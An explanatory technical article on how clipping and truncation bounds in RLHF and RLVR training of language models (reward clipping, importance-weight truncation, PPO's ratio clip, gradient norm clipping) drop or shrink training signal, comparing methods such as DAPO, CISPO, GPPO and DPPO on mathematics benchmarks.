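# What Clipping and Truncation Discard in Alignment Training

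## What are the bounds, and where do they act in training?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making the higher-scoring actions more likely. Developers apply it to a language model late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scorer gives each one a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Companies use it to make models more helpful and less harmful, and increasingly to make them better at mathematics and programming.

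Without limits, the procedure is unstable. One extreme reward, or one token (a word or piece of a word) whose probability has shifted a lot, can change the parameters so much that the model gets worse. Training programs therefore limit four quantities. Reward clipping limits the scores. Truncation limits the importance weights, which correct for data that a slightly different model produced. The ratio clip in PPO, a widely used training algorithm, limits how far a token's probability can move on one batch of data. Gradient norm clipping limits the size of the final update. All four steady training by removing or weakening part of the signal. Because they act on extreme values, the part they remove is not a random sample of the data.

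### Where the rewards come from

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes RLHF in three stages. Developers first fine-tune the language model on responses that people wrote. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model that scores the preferred response higher. Finally, they train the language model by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores as rewards. Because the language model may learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates, developers usually subtract a penalty for its KL divergence, a measure of how far its probabilities have moved from those of the model they started with.

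The fit depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward leaves it unchanged. The zero point of the scale is therefore a convention, which matters when clipping rewards to a fixed range.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. Lambert (2026), a textbook also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of the primes below 20. The checker returns 1 if it finds 77 in the response. Rewards of 0 and 1 are already bounded, so reward clipping has little effect. The other three bounds work the same way with a checker as with a reward model, and much of the recent evidence about them comes from RLVR on mathematics.

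### From a reward to a gradient

A language model under training is a policy: given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The basic policy gradient, the formula behind all the methods below, is

g = average over sampled responses of Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the token at position t, sₜ is the prompt plus everything written before that token, and π is the policy. The gradient ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the token more likely. The advantage, Aₜ, measures how much better the result was than expected. The update makes the token more likely if Aₜ is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a strength set by the size of Aₜ.

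Comparing a reward with what was expected requires a baseline, and the two most common algorithms compute it differently. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, from 2017) trains a second network to predict the reward from each point in the response, so every token can have its own advantage. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization, from DeepSeek's work on mathematical reasoning) samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct, every token in those two gets the same positive advantage, regardless of how much it contributed to the answer.

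GRPO keeps PPO's ratio clip. An earlier algorithm, TRPO, confined each update to a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the old one that the collected data remain reliable. This required second-order calculations that took a lot of computation. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (2026) describes PPO's clip as a first-order approximation to TRPO that takes little computation, and as a central component of current algorithms for language models.

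### One training step, in order

1. The rollout policy, written μ, samples the responses. This is usually a copy of the model running in a fast inference engine. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for a popular open-source implementation, sets eight responses per prompt as the default.
2. A reward model or checking program scores each response. Reward clipping acts here: it replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range.
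3. The trainer turns rewards into advantages, using PPO's value network or GRPO's comparison within the group.
4. The training engine recalculates each token's probability under the old policy, the copy of the model saved before this round of updates. Dividing that probability by the one under μ gives an importance weight. Truncation caps weights that are too large. Masking, a harsher alternative, sets them to zero.
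5. The trainer takes a portion of the batch, a mini-batch, and divides each token's current probability by its probability under the old policy. This is the ratio r. The ratio clip acts here, and removes a token's gradient once r has passed a limit in the direction the advantage favours.
6. The trainer adds the contributions of all the tokens into one gradient. Gradient norm clipping acts on the total: if the gradient is longer than a threshold, the trainer scales it down to that length.
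7. The optimiser changes the parameters, and the trainer returns to item 5 with the next mini-batch. When it has used up the batch, it samples new responses.

Items 4 and 5 fit in a single formula. Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (verl is another open-source training library), gives the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

L = −E[ w · min( r A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε) A ) ]

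E averages over tokens sampled from μ. The importance weight w corrects for the difference between the rollout policy and the old policy, while the minimum and the clip restrain the difference between the old policy and the current one. The constant ε sets how far r may move. Reward clipping happens before A enters the formula, and gradient norm clipping happens later.

It helps to follow one token through. Suppose the inference engine gave it a probability of 0.010, and the training engine, with identical parameters, gives 0.011. The importance weight is 1.1. After two updates the token's probability has risen to 0.015, so r is 0.015/0.011, or about 1.36. With ε at 0.2 the upper limit is 1.2. If the advantage is positive, the token now contributes nothing, and will go on contributing nothing until its ratio falls back below the limit. (The product of 1.1 and 1.36 is 1.5, which is simply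 the current probability over the one at sampling time. The two factors split a single correction in two.)

Some programs skip the recalculation in item 4 and use the inference engine's probabilities as the old ones. Lambert points out that the ratio then reflects both differences, and differs from 1 even before the first update.

### Why the data go off-policy

The policy gradient formula assumes on-policy data, meaning responses from the exact policy that the trainer is about to update. This holds at most for the first update on a batch. That update changes the parameters, so the rest of the batch is off-policy, meaning it came from an earlier version of the policy.

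Discarding each batch after one update would solve this, but generating long responses is often the slowest part of training, so trainers reuse each batch. Lambert says one to four updates per batch is typical, with wide variation. DAPO, a variant of GRPO for reasoning models, makes 16. Tülu 3, an open training recipe, makes four for its models with 8 and 70 billion parameters but only one for its 405-billion model, for stability. Even a single pass over a batch can include off-policy updates. The sample settings in verl's *Config Explanation* make one pass over each batch of 1,024 prompts, but the trainer processes 256 prompts at a time, so it makes four updates. By the time it trains on the last quarter of the responses, it has already updated the policy three times.

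When each batch gets only one gradient update and the old probabilities come from the training engine, every ratio equals 1 and the ratio clip has no effect. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) makes this point to argue for a constraint that does not depend on the ratio. Hugging Face's trainer defaults to one iteration per batch, so a user's choice of ε may never matter. Lambert notes that in RLHF runs of this kind, the KL penalty is the main restraint on the policy.

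Importance weights can exceed their caps even when the ratio clip is inactive, because reuse is only one way for data to go off-policy. *Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025) lists several others. Inference and training engines round numbers differently and run different code, so they assign different probabilities even with identical parameters. In large systems, the machines that sample responses often use parameters a few updates old while training continues elsewhere. Some trainers also replay stored responses from earlier in the run.

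### Bias and variance

An estimate from a sample can be wrong because of variance or bias. Variance is how much the estimate changes from one sample to another, and bias is error that remains however much data one collects. Most bounds on training reduce variance but add some bias.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the rollout policy opened its response to a prompt with a particular word 1% of the time, and the current policy would do so 10% of the time. Responses with that opening earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, so the current policy's true average reward is 0.10. A trainer with samples only from the rollout policy can estimate this average by weighting each sample. Responses with the rare opening get a weight of 0.10/0.01 = 10, and the others get 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. The estimate is right on average, but it may be far off in any one batch of 100 samples. There is a 37%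 chance that the rare opening never appears, which gives an estimate of 0, while three appearances give 0.30. The estimate's standard deviation is about 0.10, as large as the true average.

Capping the weights at 2 reduces the rare opening's weight from 10 to 2. The average estimate and the standard deviation both fall to 0.02, a fifth of their previous values, so the cap reduces noise but also biases the estimate. Measured by mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias, the capped estimate is better up to about 150 samples and worse beyond that. The case for bounds is that batches are finite and a noisy gradient can do lasting damage, so lower variance can be worth some bias.

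Lambert describes truncation as accepting a small bias in return for bounded variance. The size of the bias depends on how much of the weighted reward the cap cuts off, and a few samples can account for most of that reward. In the example, only about 1% of the samples have weights above the cap, yet the bias is 80% of the true value. The whole reduction comes from the opening that the policy had begun to use more often, because the common openings have weights of 0.91, well under the cap.

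### Three kinds of loss

Some bounds set a signal to zero. The ratio clip does this to tokens, and masking does it to tokens or whole responses. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese reasoning model, makes the clip's effect explicit by rewriting the clip as a mask that multiplies each token's term by 0 or 1. The importance weight used for masking usually stays fixed for the whole batch, so a masked response never contributes. A clipped token, by contrast, may have contributed to earlier updates if the trainer makes several passes over the batch. If the trainer makes one pass in mini-batches, the clip can drop a token on its only appearance.

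Truncation and gradient norm clipping shrink a signal without changing its direction. A truncated sample still pushes the policy the right way, but more weakly than it should. Norm clipping in its usual form scales the whole gradient by one factor, so the contribution of every token in the mini-batch shrinks by the same proportion, including tokens that did not contribute to the excess norm. The update then counts for less relative to other updates.

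Reward clipping can make different rewards equal. Suppose the range runs from −5 to 5, one response scores −6 for being curt, and another scores −60 for being dangerous. Both become −5, so training can't treat them differently. This is arguably the most complete loss of information from clipping, because the two responses will stay equal as long as the range is unchanged. In contrast, repetition can make up for a weak signal, and a token that the clip drops in one batch may contribute in a later one.

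| Bound | Where it acts | What happens to the signal | Example setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward clipping | On scores, before advantages | Different values become equal | A range the developer chooses |
| Truncation | On importance weights | Shrinks | Cap of 2.0 per token (verl) |
| Masking | On importance weights | Becomes zero | Whole response out above 3.0 (Hugging Face) |
| Ratio clip | In the loss, at every update | Becomes zero | ε = 0.2 (verl, Hugging Face) |
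| Gradient norm clipping | On the finished gradient, at every update | Shrinks | Maximum length 1.0 (verl, Hugging Face) |

Truncation and masking can treat the same response very differently. If the token weights in a long answer multiply to 5, the Hugging Face default for responses from a separate inference engine discards the answer. The verl settings keep it and truncate only the individual token weights above 2.

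### Why the loss is silent

Training doesn't produce an error when the bounds remove something. A zero gradient is a normal result of the calculation, the other tokens still update the parameters, and the average reward can keep rising regardless of what was removed.

The standard logs record that the bounds were active. RLinf's *Training Metrics*, the documentation of another training library, defines a clip fraction and a gradient norm, each a single number per update. Hugging Face also reports clipping at the lower and upper limits separately. For importance weights, SWIFT's *training inference mismatch* defines the fraction of samples that the correction truncated or masked. All of these are counts or averages. In a batch of 1,024 responses with 512 tokens each, a clip fraction of 0.1% is about 524 tokens. The figure is the same whether those tokens were commas scattered through the batch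 or the opening words of every response in which the model declined a dangerous request.

The clip fraction can overstate how many tokens lose their gradient to clipping. Lambert warns that many implementations count every token whose ratio lies outside the permitted interval, although the clip removes the gradient only when the ratio has moved in the direction the advantage favours. For example, a token that has become much less likely despite a positive advantage is counted even though it still trains normally.

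Effective sample size, which SWIFT also reports, measures how evenly the importance weights are spread, with 1 as the ideal. In the invented case of the rare opening, it is 0.55 on the original weights, which correctly indicates that a few samples dominate. When computed on the capped weights, it is 0.99, so the batch looks almost perfectly on-policy even though the cap has removed four fifths of the signal from the rare opening.

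## Which tokens does PPO's ratio clip drop?

A clip fraction is only a count, but the rule behind it makes some tokens far more likely than others to be in it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed that rule for simulated robots and Atari games. For each sampled action, which in a language model is a token, PPO maximises

min( r A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε) A )

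Here r is the probability ratio and A is the advantage. The clip function returns r when r lies between 1−ε and 1+ε, and otherwise returns the nearer limit. Schulman and colleagues tried ε at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on seven simulated robotics tasks, and 0.2 scored best. *DAPO* (2025) describes 0.2 as the default in most algorithms. Language model training thus uses a limit chosen on simulated robots, whose policy was a bell curve over movements. A language model instead chooses from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, nearly all of them improbable at any given position.

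### The gradient, case by case

The old probability is fixed, so the gradient of r is r ∇ log π. When the minimum is r A, the token contributes r A ∇ log π to the update. When the minimum is the clipped term and r lies outside the interval, that term is a constant such as 1.2 A, so the token contributes nothing.

Inside the interval, the two terms are equal and the token contributes its usual gradient. Outside it, the sign of the advantage determines which term is smaller. Suppose ε is 0.2 and r is 1.3. With an advantage of +1, the terms are 1.3 and 1.2, and the minimum is 1.2, a constant with no gradient. With an advantage of −1, they are −1.3 and −1.2, and the minimum is −1.3, which still depends on r.

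| Advantage | Ratio | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above 1+ε | (1+ε) A | Zero |
| Positive | Below 1−ε | r A | r A ∇ log π |
| Negative | Below 1−ε | (1−ε) A | Zero |
| Negative | Above 1+ε | r A | r A ∇ log π |

*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) derives the same four cases for a ratio averaged over a whole response. The gradient vanishes only when the policy has already moved past the limit in the direction the advantage favours. If a token in a good response has become less likely, or a token in a bad response more likely, training still corrects it, however far the ratio has moved. Schulman and colleagues took the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms so that the objective would be a pessimistic estimate, never higher than the unclipped one. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases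 Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that clipping at the lower limit raises entropy, while clipping at the upper limit reduces it.

The surviving gradients are also unequal because each is multiplied by r. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, point out that r can't exceed 1+ε when the advantage is positive but has no upper limit when the advantage is negative. If a token in a bad response has become three times as likely since sampling, the gradient that lowers its probability is multiplied by three.

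### The first update and the later ones

At the first update on a batch, the current and old policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and the clip drops no tokens. Each later update on the same batch is another opportunity for the clip to drop tokens.

When a single pass is split into mini-batches, the clip can drop a token before the trainer has used it, because all tokens share the same parameters. If updates on earlier responses make "Wait" more likely after a failed calculation, they also make it more likely in similar places in later responses. Dropping those later instances is arguably reasonable, since their probability has already risen by more than 20%, as intended. The absolute size of a 20% increase depends on the token's starting probability.

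Trainers that take their old probabilities from the inference engine are an exception, since their ratios differ from 1 at the start. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou et al., 2026) compared the training and inference engines on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with identical parameters and found that the ratio between their probabilities was highly volatile for low-probability tokens. Such a trainer can therefore clip a low-probability token on the first update because of a numerical discrepancy.

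Another source of erratic ratios in the same model is its mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Zheng and colleagues found that after a single update, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same response were different. Token ratios then fluctuated so much that GRPO needed to replay the old choice of experts to train properly.

### Why rare tokens reach the limit first

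With ε at 0.2, a token at probability 0.001 can rise to 0.0012 before the clip removes its gradient. A token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6, an increase 500 times as large. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, bound the increase at ε times the old probability. *DAPO* makes the same point with a token at 0.9, whose nominal ceiling is 1.08. Because no probability can exceed 1, the upper clip can never apply to that token or to any other that starts above 1/1.2 (about 0.83).

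Rare tokens also get to their ceiling with less of a push. A language model gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. If one token's logit rises by d while the others stay put, its ratio becomes

r = eᵈ / (1 − p + p eᵈ)

where p is its old probability. Setting r to 1.2 gives the rise in the logit that takes a token to the limit.

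| Old probability | Ceiling at ε = 0.2 | Room to rise | Logit rise that reaches the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0012 | 0.0002 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 1.79 |
| 0.9 | None | 0.1 | Never |

A token at 0.8 needs a logit rise about ten times that of a token at 0.001. The gradient widens the gap, because the slope of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p. That is 0.999 for the rare token and 0.2 for the common one, so the same advantage pushes the rare token about five times as hard. (Real updates change shared parameters and not single logits, so these figures are only a guide.)

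Unlike the upper clip, the lower clip can affect a token at any starting probability, because a fall of 20% is always possible. But a token at 0.99 reaches the lower limit only if its logit falls by 3.3, compared with 0.22 for a token at 0.001.

If the upper limit were an exact cap for each batch, a token's probability could grow by a factor of at most 1.2 per batch. Going from 0.001 to 0.5, a 500-fold increase, would then take 35 batches, while going from 0.5 to 0.9 would take four. Raising the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, as *DAPO* recommends, would reduce the 35 batches to 26. These counts are optimistic because they assume that the token appears in good responses in every batch. At a position where a token has probability 0.001, a group of eight responses includes it less than 1% of the time.

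### Why the limit is not an exact cap

The trainer checks the ratio only before each update. A token with a ratio of 1.19 is inside the interval and gets its full gradient, so if the update raises its logit by 0.3, its ratio ends at about 1.6. The clip does not limit the first update on each batch. When the next batch begins, the old policy is reset to the current policy, so the token keeps any probability it gained. At a factor of 1.6 per batch, a token's probability climbs from 0.001 to 0.5 in 14 batches, compared with 35 at a factor of 1.2.

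A clipped token's probability still changes when other tokens are updated. Probabilities at a position sum to 1, so lowering the alternatives to a token raises its own probability, and shared parameters carry changes from one context to another. Adam, the usual optimiser, also keeps moving the parameters for a while in the direction of earlier gradients. The clipped token's own term has a gradient of zero, so it doesn't pull the ratio back. Schulman and colleagues say only that the clip "removes the incentive" for moving the ratio outside the interval, and *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) describes it in much the same way.

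So a rare token can rise faster than the arithmetic suggests. But given similar pushes, it still loses its own gradient before a common token does, and any further rise depends on what happens to the other tokens.

### Ratio against total variation

Whether this treatment of rare tokens is a fault depends on what the clip is for. If it is meant to keep the policy inside a trust region, it needs a measure of how far the policy has moved. One standard measure is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over the whole vocabulary. Qi and colleagues note that this equals half the average of |r − 1| over tokens sampled from the old policy. PPO tests |r − 1| on only the one sampled token, which gives a noisy estimate of that average.

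Their example shows how misleading the ratio of a single sampled token can be. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, far above the upper limit, although less than 0.01 of the probability has moved. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.808, just inside a lower limit of 0.8, although 0.19 of the probability has moved. The clip blocks further increases in the first token's probability but does not yet restrict changes to the second's.

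KL divergence, another reasonable measure, supports the ratio clip more than total variation does. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* proves that changing one token's probability p by a small amount δ produces a KL divergence of at least about δ²/(2p(1−p)), so the same change produces a larger divergence when the token is rarer. If every token had the same small limit on total variation, tokens at 0.001 and 0.5 could change by equal amounts. With the same small limit on KL divergence, the common token could change by about 16 times as much. The ratio clip lets it rise by 500 times as much. Some extra caution about rare tokens is therefore defensible, but the ratio clip applies far more than either measure would. In the example from Qi and colleagues, the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 is about 19 times as large as the rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 by both measures,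 if the other tokens keep their relative proportions.

A better argument for the clip is that it reduces variance. The gradient of an unclipped token is multiplied by its ratio r, so without the clip, a token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 100 would count a hundred times as much as it would at a ratio of 1. One such token could dominate a mini-batch even if the policy had hardly changed. This is a reason to limit the token's weight, but dropping the token is only one way to do that.

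### What the clipped tokens are

In experiments, clipped tokens tended to have low probability, as the arithmetic suggests. *DAPO* found that the tokens stopped by the upper clip had a mean probability below 0.2 in its mathematics experiments with Qwen2.5-32B. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same problems, using GRPO with an upper limit of 0.28 and a lower limit of 0.2. The clipped tokens typically had a probability below 0.15 when sampled. They also tended to come from positions with high entropy, where the model had spread its probability over many continuations.

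To find out which tokens these were, Qi and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with GRPO and stopped at step 50. They collected tokens with a ratio above 1.28 from good responses and tokens with a ratio below 0.8 from bad responses, and published the 50 most frequent in each set.

- **Good responses, blocked from rising further.** The list includes "Wait", "Instead", "Next", "Since", "Identify" and "consider". It also includes "the", "in", "to", "are", several digits, brackets, line breaks, the plus and equals signs, and a few words that probably came from particular problems, such as "spiral" and "vector".
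- **Bad responses, blocked from falling further.** "However", "Wait", "Thus", "So", "Since" and "but" appear here, among "the", "a", "of", "is", commas, full stops, the digits from 0 to 5, and mathematical symbols.

Qi and colleagues conclude that the clip interferes with numbers, mathematical symbols and reasoning words, which are often critical to the task. Their lists support a weaker claim, because they rank tokens by how often the clip removed their gradient, without dividing by how often each token occurred. "The" and the comma would appear on almost any list of frequent tokens in English text, and digits on any list from mathematics. Showing that the clip singles out "Wait" would require comparing the share of its occurrences that lost their gradient with the same share for "the".

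Ordinary words on the list are consistent with the finding about probability, because a word that is common in general can be improbable in a particular context. If the model assigns high probability to a number but samples "the", then "the" is a rare token there. The clip responds to a word's probability in its context, which a list of words doesn't show.

*MiniMax-M1* describes GRPO training on a base model with an unusual attention design, where long chains of reasoning failed to develop as hoped. After a series of ablations, the developers attributed this to the clip. Words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha", which often mark a change of direction in an argument, had low probabilities in the base model. Their ratios were therefore likely to be high after the first update on each batch, and the clip then excluded them from later updates. With 16 rounds of updates per batch,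 such a token could contribute to only one. The developers responded with CISPO, which caps the token's weight but keeps its gradient.

MiniMax describes words with high ratios, which are subject to the upper clip, but only one of its four examples, "Wait", is on the corresponding list from Qi and colleagues. "However" is on their other list, where the clip stops it from becoming less likely, and "Recheck" and "Aha" are on neither. This mismatch doesn't refute MiniMax's account, because its developers say the problem was particularly pronounced in their architecture, and a word can lose most of its gradient without being frequent enough for a top 50. But MiniMax gives examples without rates, so its account can't fill the gap in the lists.

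"Wait" is on both lists, so the clip limits how much its probability rises in correct answers and how much it falls in incorrect ones. The lists don't show which effect is larger, so they can't establish that clipping makes a model reconsider its work less often.

A third audit, in *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), sorts clipped tokens by entropy. It finds that the upper clip mostly drops high-entropy tokens, including important reasoning words, and does so more often as entropy rises, even with *DAPO*'s higher limit. The lower clip often drops low-entropy tokens, mainly formatting and useless code. The lower-clip result fits the commas and symbols on the second list from Qi and colleagues, but not "However" and "Thus". The evidence that clipping drops reasoning words is therefore more consistent for the upper clip than for the lower one.

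The word lists come from math problems with checkable answers. In RLHF, the improbable words would be different, such as those that set an unusual tone or begin a refusal. The same arithmetic would apply to them, but these audits can't show how often the clip would drop them.

### How many tokens the clip drops

Published clip fractions range from about 0.1% to over 15%, depending mainly on whether the method clips tokens or whole responses. For RLHF, *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) measured PPO's clip fraction on models that summarised posts or answered as an assistant. For mathematics, Chen and colleagues give a general figure for GRPO and a detailed one for a run in which a coin flip decided each reward. *DCPO* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on four models.

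Two of the figures concern GSPO, which Zheng and colleagues introduced. It replaces the token ratios with their geometric mean over the response, and clips either the whole response or none of it. Averaging brings the ratio very close to 1, so GSPO uses a much narrower clip range than PPO. *Rethinking GSPO* (2025) set it at 0.0004.

| Source | Method and setting | Share clipped |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues | PPO in RLHF, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B | Under 5% on average |
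| Chen and colleagues | GRPO in general | Usually under 1% |
| Chen and colleagues | GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards, ε = 0.2 | About 0.1%, never above 0.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | GSPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Over 11% on average |
| Yang and colleagues | GSPO, Qwen2.5-14B | Over 15% on average |
| *Rethinking GSPO* | GSPO, limits of 0.0004 | 9.5% of responses on average, up to 17.2% |

These numbers are not strictly comparable. Yang and colleagues count only tokens that clipping excluded from the update. *Rethinking GSPO* counts every response outside the limits (4.6% above and 4.9% below), whatever the sign of the advantage, so its figure may include responses that still contributed to the update. The lowest figure comes from a run with a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁷ and random rewards unrelated to the answers. Such rewards give successive updates no consistent direction, which may have kept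 the ratios close to 1.

The fraction of tokens clipped also changes during training. Under GRPO, Yang and colleagues saw it rise in their models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and gradually fall in those with 7 and 14 billion. Under *DAPO*'s settings, it rose in all four models despite the higher upper limit. The fraction spiked occasionally under both methods, so an average over training can hide the batches where the clip removed the most tokens.

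A fraction of 0.1% comes to about four tokens in a response of 4,096. Chen and colleagues calculate that, at the settings of their random-reward run, the upper clip changes the objective by at most about a seventeenth of its unclipped size. This understates the clip's effect on learning, which depends on the objective's gradient and not its value. When a token's ratio is 1.25 and the limit is 1.2, the clip changes the token's value by only 4% but removes its whole gradient.

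A comparison of GSPO and GRPO shows that the number of dropped tokens is a poor guide to the damage. Zheng and colleagues found that GSPO clipped about a hundred times as large a share of tokens as GRPO, and adjusting the limits didn't close the gap. GSPO still learned more from the same amount of computation. They take this as evidence that GRPO's token-by-token gradients are noisy, while Yang and colleagues see GSPO's high fractions as wasted information. The comparison can't settle which reading is right, because the two algorithms also weight the surviving tokens differently. GSPO drops whole responses, so it loses commas along with words like "Wait", whereas GRPO drops far fewer tokens, mainly ones that were improbable where they appeared.

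## Does training improve when the dropped tokens are kept?

A good test of what clipped tokens contribute to training is to restore their gradient, change nothing else, and see whether the model learns more. Counting the tokens can't show this. Several developers have proposed ways to restore the gradient, and nearly all of them tested their method on math problems with checkable answers, but most of the tests also changed other things.

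### One token under each method

In all of these methods, a token adds the following to the gradient:

M · w · A ∇ log π

M is a mask, either 0 or 1, and w is a weight. In PPO and GRPO, w is the ratio r, and M becomes 0 when r rises above an upper limit while the advantage is positive, or falls below a lower limit while the advantage is negative.

If a token had probability 0.01 when the model sampled it and has probability 0.04 after some updates on the same batch, its probability ratio r is 4. If the response has an advantage of +1 and ε is 0.2, PPO's mask is 0 and the token contributes nothing to the gradient.

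**Clip-Higher**, from *DAPO*, raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. The token now loses its gradient at a probability of 0.0128 instead of 0.012, so it still contributes nothing at 0.04.

**CISPO**, from *MiniMax-M1*, removes the mask and caps the weight. It treats the capped ratio as a fixed multiplier and takes the gradient through log π, so tokens above the cap still contribute to the gradient. With a cap of 3, a token whose ratio is above 3 gets a weight of 3. MiniMax set no lower bound on the weight. It did not publish its cap, so later papers that test CISPO have used caps from 3 to 101.

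Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced **GPPO** in *Klear-Reasoner*, a report on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. GPPO keeps the gradient of a clipped token but sets its weight to the limit that the token passed, which is 1.28 here. Tokens that PPO would not clip keep their usual weight, r. GPPO therefore leaves the weight uncapped when a token in a bad response has become much more likely, whereas CISPO caps it. Su and colleagues describe another difference, that CISPO sets a minimum weight for tokens in good responses, but MiniMax's own settings have no such minimum.

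**ASPO** (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps PPO's mask, so the token at 0.04 still contributes nothing. It changes the weights of the surviving tokens in good responses from r to 1/r, on the reasoning that a token whose probability lags needs a larger update. If the token had instead fallen to 0.0025 despite the good result, PPO would give it a weight of 0.25 and ASPO a weight of 4, unless a separate cap applied. ASPO therefore adjusts only tokens that the clip kept, although Wang and colleagues found that it also slowed the growth of the clip fraction.

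**DPPO**, from Qi and colleagues, keeps a mask but bases it on how much probability has moved. Its simplest version compares the token's current probability with its probability under the rollout policy, and removes the gradient if the difference exceeds a threshold such as 0.2. The example token has moved by 0.03, so it keeps its full weight of 4 and would lose its gradient only if its probability rose above 0.21. Like PPO, DPPO never removes the gradient of a token that is moving back towards its old probability. Qi and colleagues estimate that DPPO saves about a quarter of the training compute because it doesn't need to recalculate the old probabilities.

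The table gives the weight of the same token, which started at 0.01, in four situations. It uses *DAPO*'s limits for GPPO and ASPO.

| Method | Good response, now 0.0125 | Good response, now 0.04 | Good response, now 0.0025 | Bad response, now 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Clip-Higher | 1.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| CISPO, cap of 3 | 1.25 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| GPPO | 1.25 | 1.28 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
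| ASPO | 0.8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| DPPO, threshold 0.2 | 1.25 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Clip-Higher does nothing for tokens in bad responses. CISPO, GPPO and DPPO restore the gradient on both sides.

### Results on mathematics

*DAPO* added its techniques to GRPO one at a time while training Qwen2.5-32B, and tested each version on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics contest. Plain GRPO scored 30%. Ignoring responses that ran over the length limit raised the score to 36%, and adding Clip-Higher raised it to 38%. The remaining techniques raised it to 50%. Clip-Higher accounts for 2 of the 20 points gained, or about 0.6 of a problem, though its share might have been different if it had been added at a different point.

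The largest gain, 8 points, came from dynamic sampling, which discards prompts whose responses all earned the same reward and samples more to replace them. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) tried a variant of DAPO on a safety task, training a model to classify text. Many groups of responses earned only zeros, so dynamic sampling kept rejecting batches until the run hit its generation limit and stopped early. GRPO trained without this problem. DAPO's overall performance is therefore weak evidence about the effect of its clip.

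*MiniMax-M1* compared losses more directly by training Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO's mathematics problems with GRPO, DAPO and CISPO. On AIME 2024, CISPO scored higher than both at the same number of steps, and matched DAPO in half the steps. CISPO also used DAPO's dynamic sampling and length penalty, so those can't explain its lead over DAPO. MiniMax found Clip-Higher less effective in its setup, which made 16 rounds of off-policy updates per batch. With only one or two rounds, there would be fewer dropped tokens to recover.

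Su and colleagues compared GPPO, CISPO and GRPO with Clip-Higher, starting from a version of Qwen3-8B-Base that they had already fine-tuned on long worked solutions. In their learning curves, GPPO did better than Clip-Higher on AIME 2024 and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. CISPO also beat Clip-Higher on AIME, but less steadily than GPPO. (The finished Klear-Reasoner scores 83.2% on AIME 2024, but its supervised version had already reached 75.6% before any reinforcement learning.)

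An outside test of GPPO was less favourable. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GPPO and with GRPO, and both scored 31.7% on AIME 2024. GPPO scored 1.3 to 6.8 points higher than GRPO on five other contests, and its average gain over all six was 3.2 points. The paper proposes a rival method, which scored 43.8% on AIME 2024, so its authors had little reason to tune GPPO carefully.

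In *DISPO*, Karaman, Rawal and colleagues (2026) compared CISPO with DAPO by training three Qwen3 base models on school and competition mathematics. Tighter bounds made their runs collapse, so they set CISPO's cap at 101, which is effectively no cap. The table gives CISPO's score minus DAPO's, in percentage points.

| Test | 8B | 14B | 30B mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +5.2 | +5.2 | +2.7 |
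| AIME 2025 | +3.3 | +1.9 | +4.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +3.3 |
| MATH-500 | −0.5 | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| Minerva | −1.3 | +0.4 | +0.8 |

Keeping every token improved results on the AIME problems for all three models. The gains on the other tests were mostly smaller, and for the 8B model they disappeared or turned into losses.

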